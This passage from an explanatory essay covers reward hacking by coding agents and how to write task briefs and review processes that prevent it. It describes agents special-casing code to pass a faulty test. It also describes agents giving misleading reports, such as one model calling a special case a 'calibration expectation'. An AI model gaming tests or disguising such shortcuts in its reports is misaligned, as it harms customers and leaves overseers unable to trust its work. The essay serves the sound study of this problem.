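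A designer can also separate the tests from the task by hiding them from the agent. Zhong and colleagues found that this reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on honest tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their honest performance recovered, but they could still write code to suit a particular test. A compromise is to show the agent one set of tests and hide a second set, which somebody has to write and maintain.

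### A brief for a coding agent, before and after

Suppose a company sells subscriptions and wants a program to calculate refunds. Its first brief reads:

> Write a function that refunds customers for the unused days of their subscription. We will accept your work when all the tests pass. Do not edit the tests.

One of the five tests concerns a customer who pays £30 for 30 days and cancels after 10. The refund should be £20, but whoever wrote the test entered £10, the value of the days already used. The agent writes a correct formula, then adds a line that returns £10 for this case. It correctly reports that all the tests pass. Every customer who cancels that subscription after 10 days then gets £10 too little.

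The revised brief is longer:

> Customers who cancel should get back what they paid for the days they did not use. Staff will send refunds without checking each one. Your task is to return the refund, given the price, the length of the subscription and the number of days used. The tests are our best attempt to check the task, and they may contain mistakes. If a test contradicts the task, follow the task, leave the test failing and tell us which one. We accept work that leaves a test failing for this reason. Use any method you like, but do not edit the tests or add special cases to satisfy them. Ask before you change anything that belongs to the billing team. If we might not expect your method, explain how it works and what it depends on.

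An agent that follows this brief returns £20, leaves one test failing and reports the conflict. The company can then correct the test.

If the company also trains agents on tasks like this, it should check which program its scoring would reward. The dishonest program passes all five tests and the honest one passes four, so a score that counts passed tests would select the dishonest program. Adding hidden tests would reverse this only if they checked the same customer against the correct refund, because the special case affects nobody else.

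The revised brief could still give the wrong result. For example, the company might charge £10 to anyone who cancels in the first two weeks, and the person who described the task might have forgotten to mention it. The test would then be right, and an agent that put the written task first would refund £10 too much. But the failing test and the agent's report would reveal the mistake before any customer received money. The agent follows the ranking only until somebody with authority can use the report to correct whichever document is wrong.

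### Reviewing a surprising solution

No brief can list every acceptable method, so its writers also need a way to assess methods they didn't expect. They could follow the Building Code of Australia, which, as Bamford describes it, sets performance requirements for buildings and lists solutions that automatically satisfy them. For instance, the exits from an open stand for 120 spectators are wide enough if their widths total 1.25 metres. A designer with a new solution can instead use tests, calculations or other evidence to show that it meets the same requirement. This lets the regulator accept an unfamiliar design without waiting to see how it performs in a fire.

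A similar rule for AI systems could have three steps:

1. Describe the solution in full, including how it works, what it depends on and whom it affects.
2. Ask the person whose purpose the brief records whether the solution serves that purpose and respects the conditions on the means.
3. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

Somebody should check the agent's description against the logs, because it may be incomplete. In the 467 runs where Ozer and Nti found cheating, only 142 of the agents' reports (30%) clearly explained the conflict between the test and the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote a special case into a temperature converter and reported that the program preserved a "calibration expectation", which a busy reader could easily have taken for good engineering.

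To find out whether a solution was intended, the reviewer should usually ask the evaluator in a test and the user in actual use, but other people may also have to agree to the method. The reviewer should ask what the purpose was before the run and record any later change separately. A collection of these decisions would also help researchers who need a true reward to apply the formal definitions of reward hacking.

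Suppose the refund agent finds that the billing team already maintains a function that calculates refunds correctly, and calls it instead of writing a new formula. A company that had recently caught agents copying answers in tests might have banned all use of existing code, and so lost a solution that is probably better than a new function. Under the review rule, the agent explains what it did, the user confirms that customers get the right refunds, and the billing team says whether it is willing to support another program that depends on its code. If it isn't, the company can reject the solution for that reason and add the condition to the next brief.

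A company whose agents finish thousands of tasks a day can't have people review every surprising solution. It could review all surprising solutions in work where mistakes can do serious harm, such as payments, and a random sample of the rest. The sample should include solutions that nobody has flagged, because the agents' reports and the monitors both miss some cheating.
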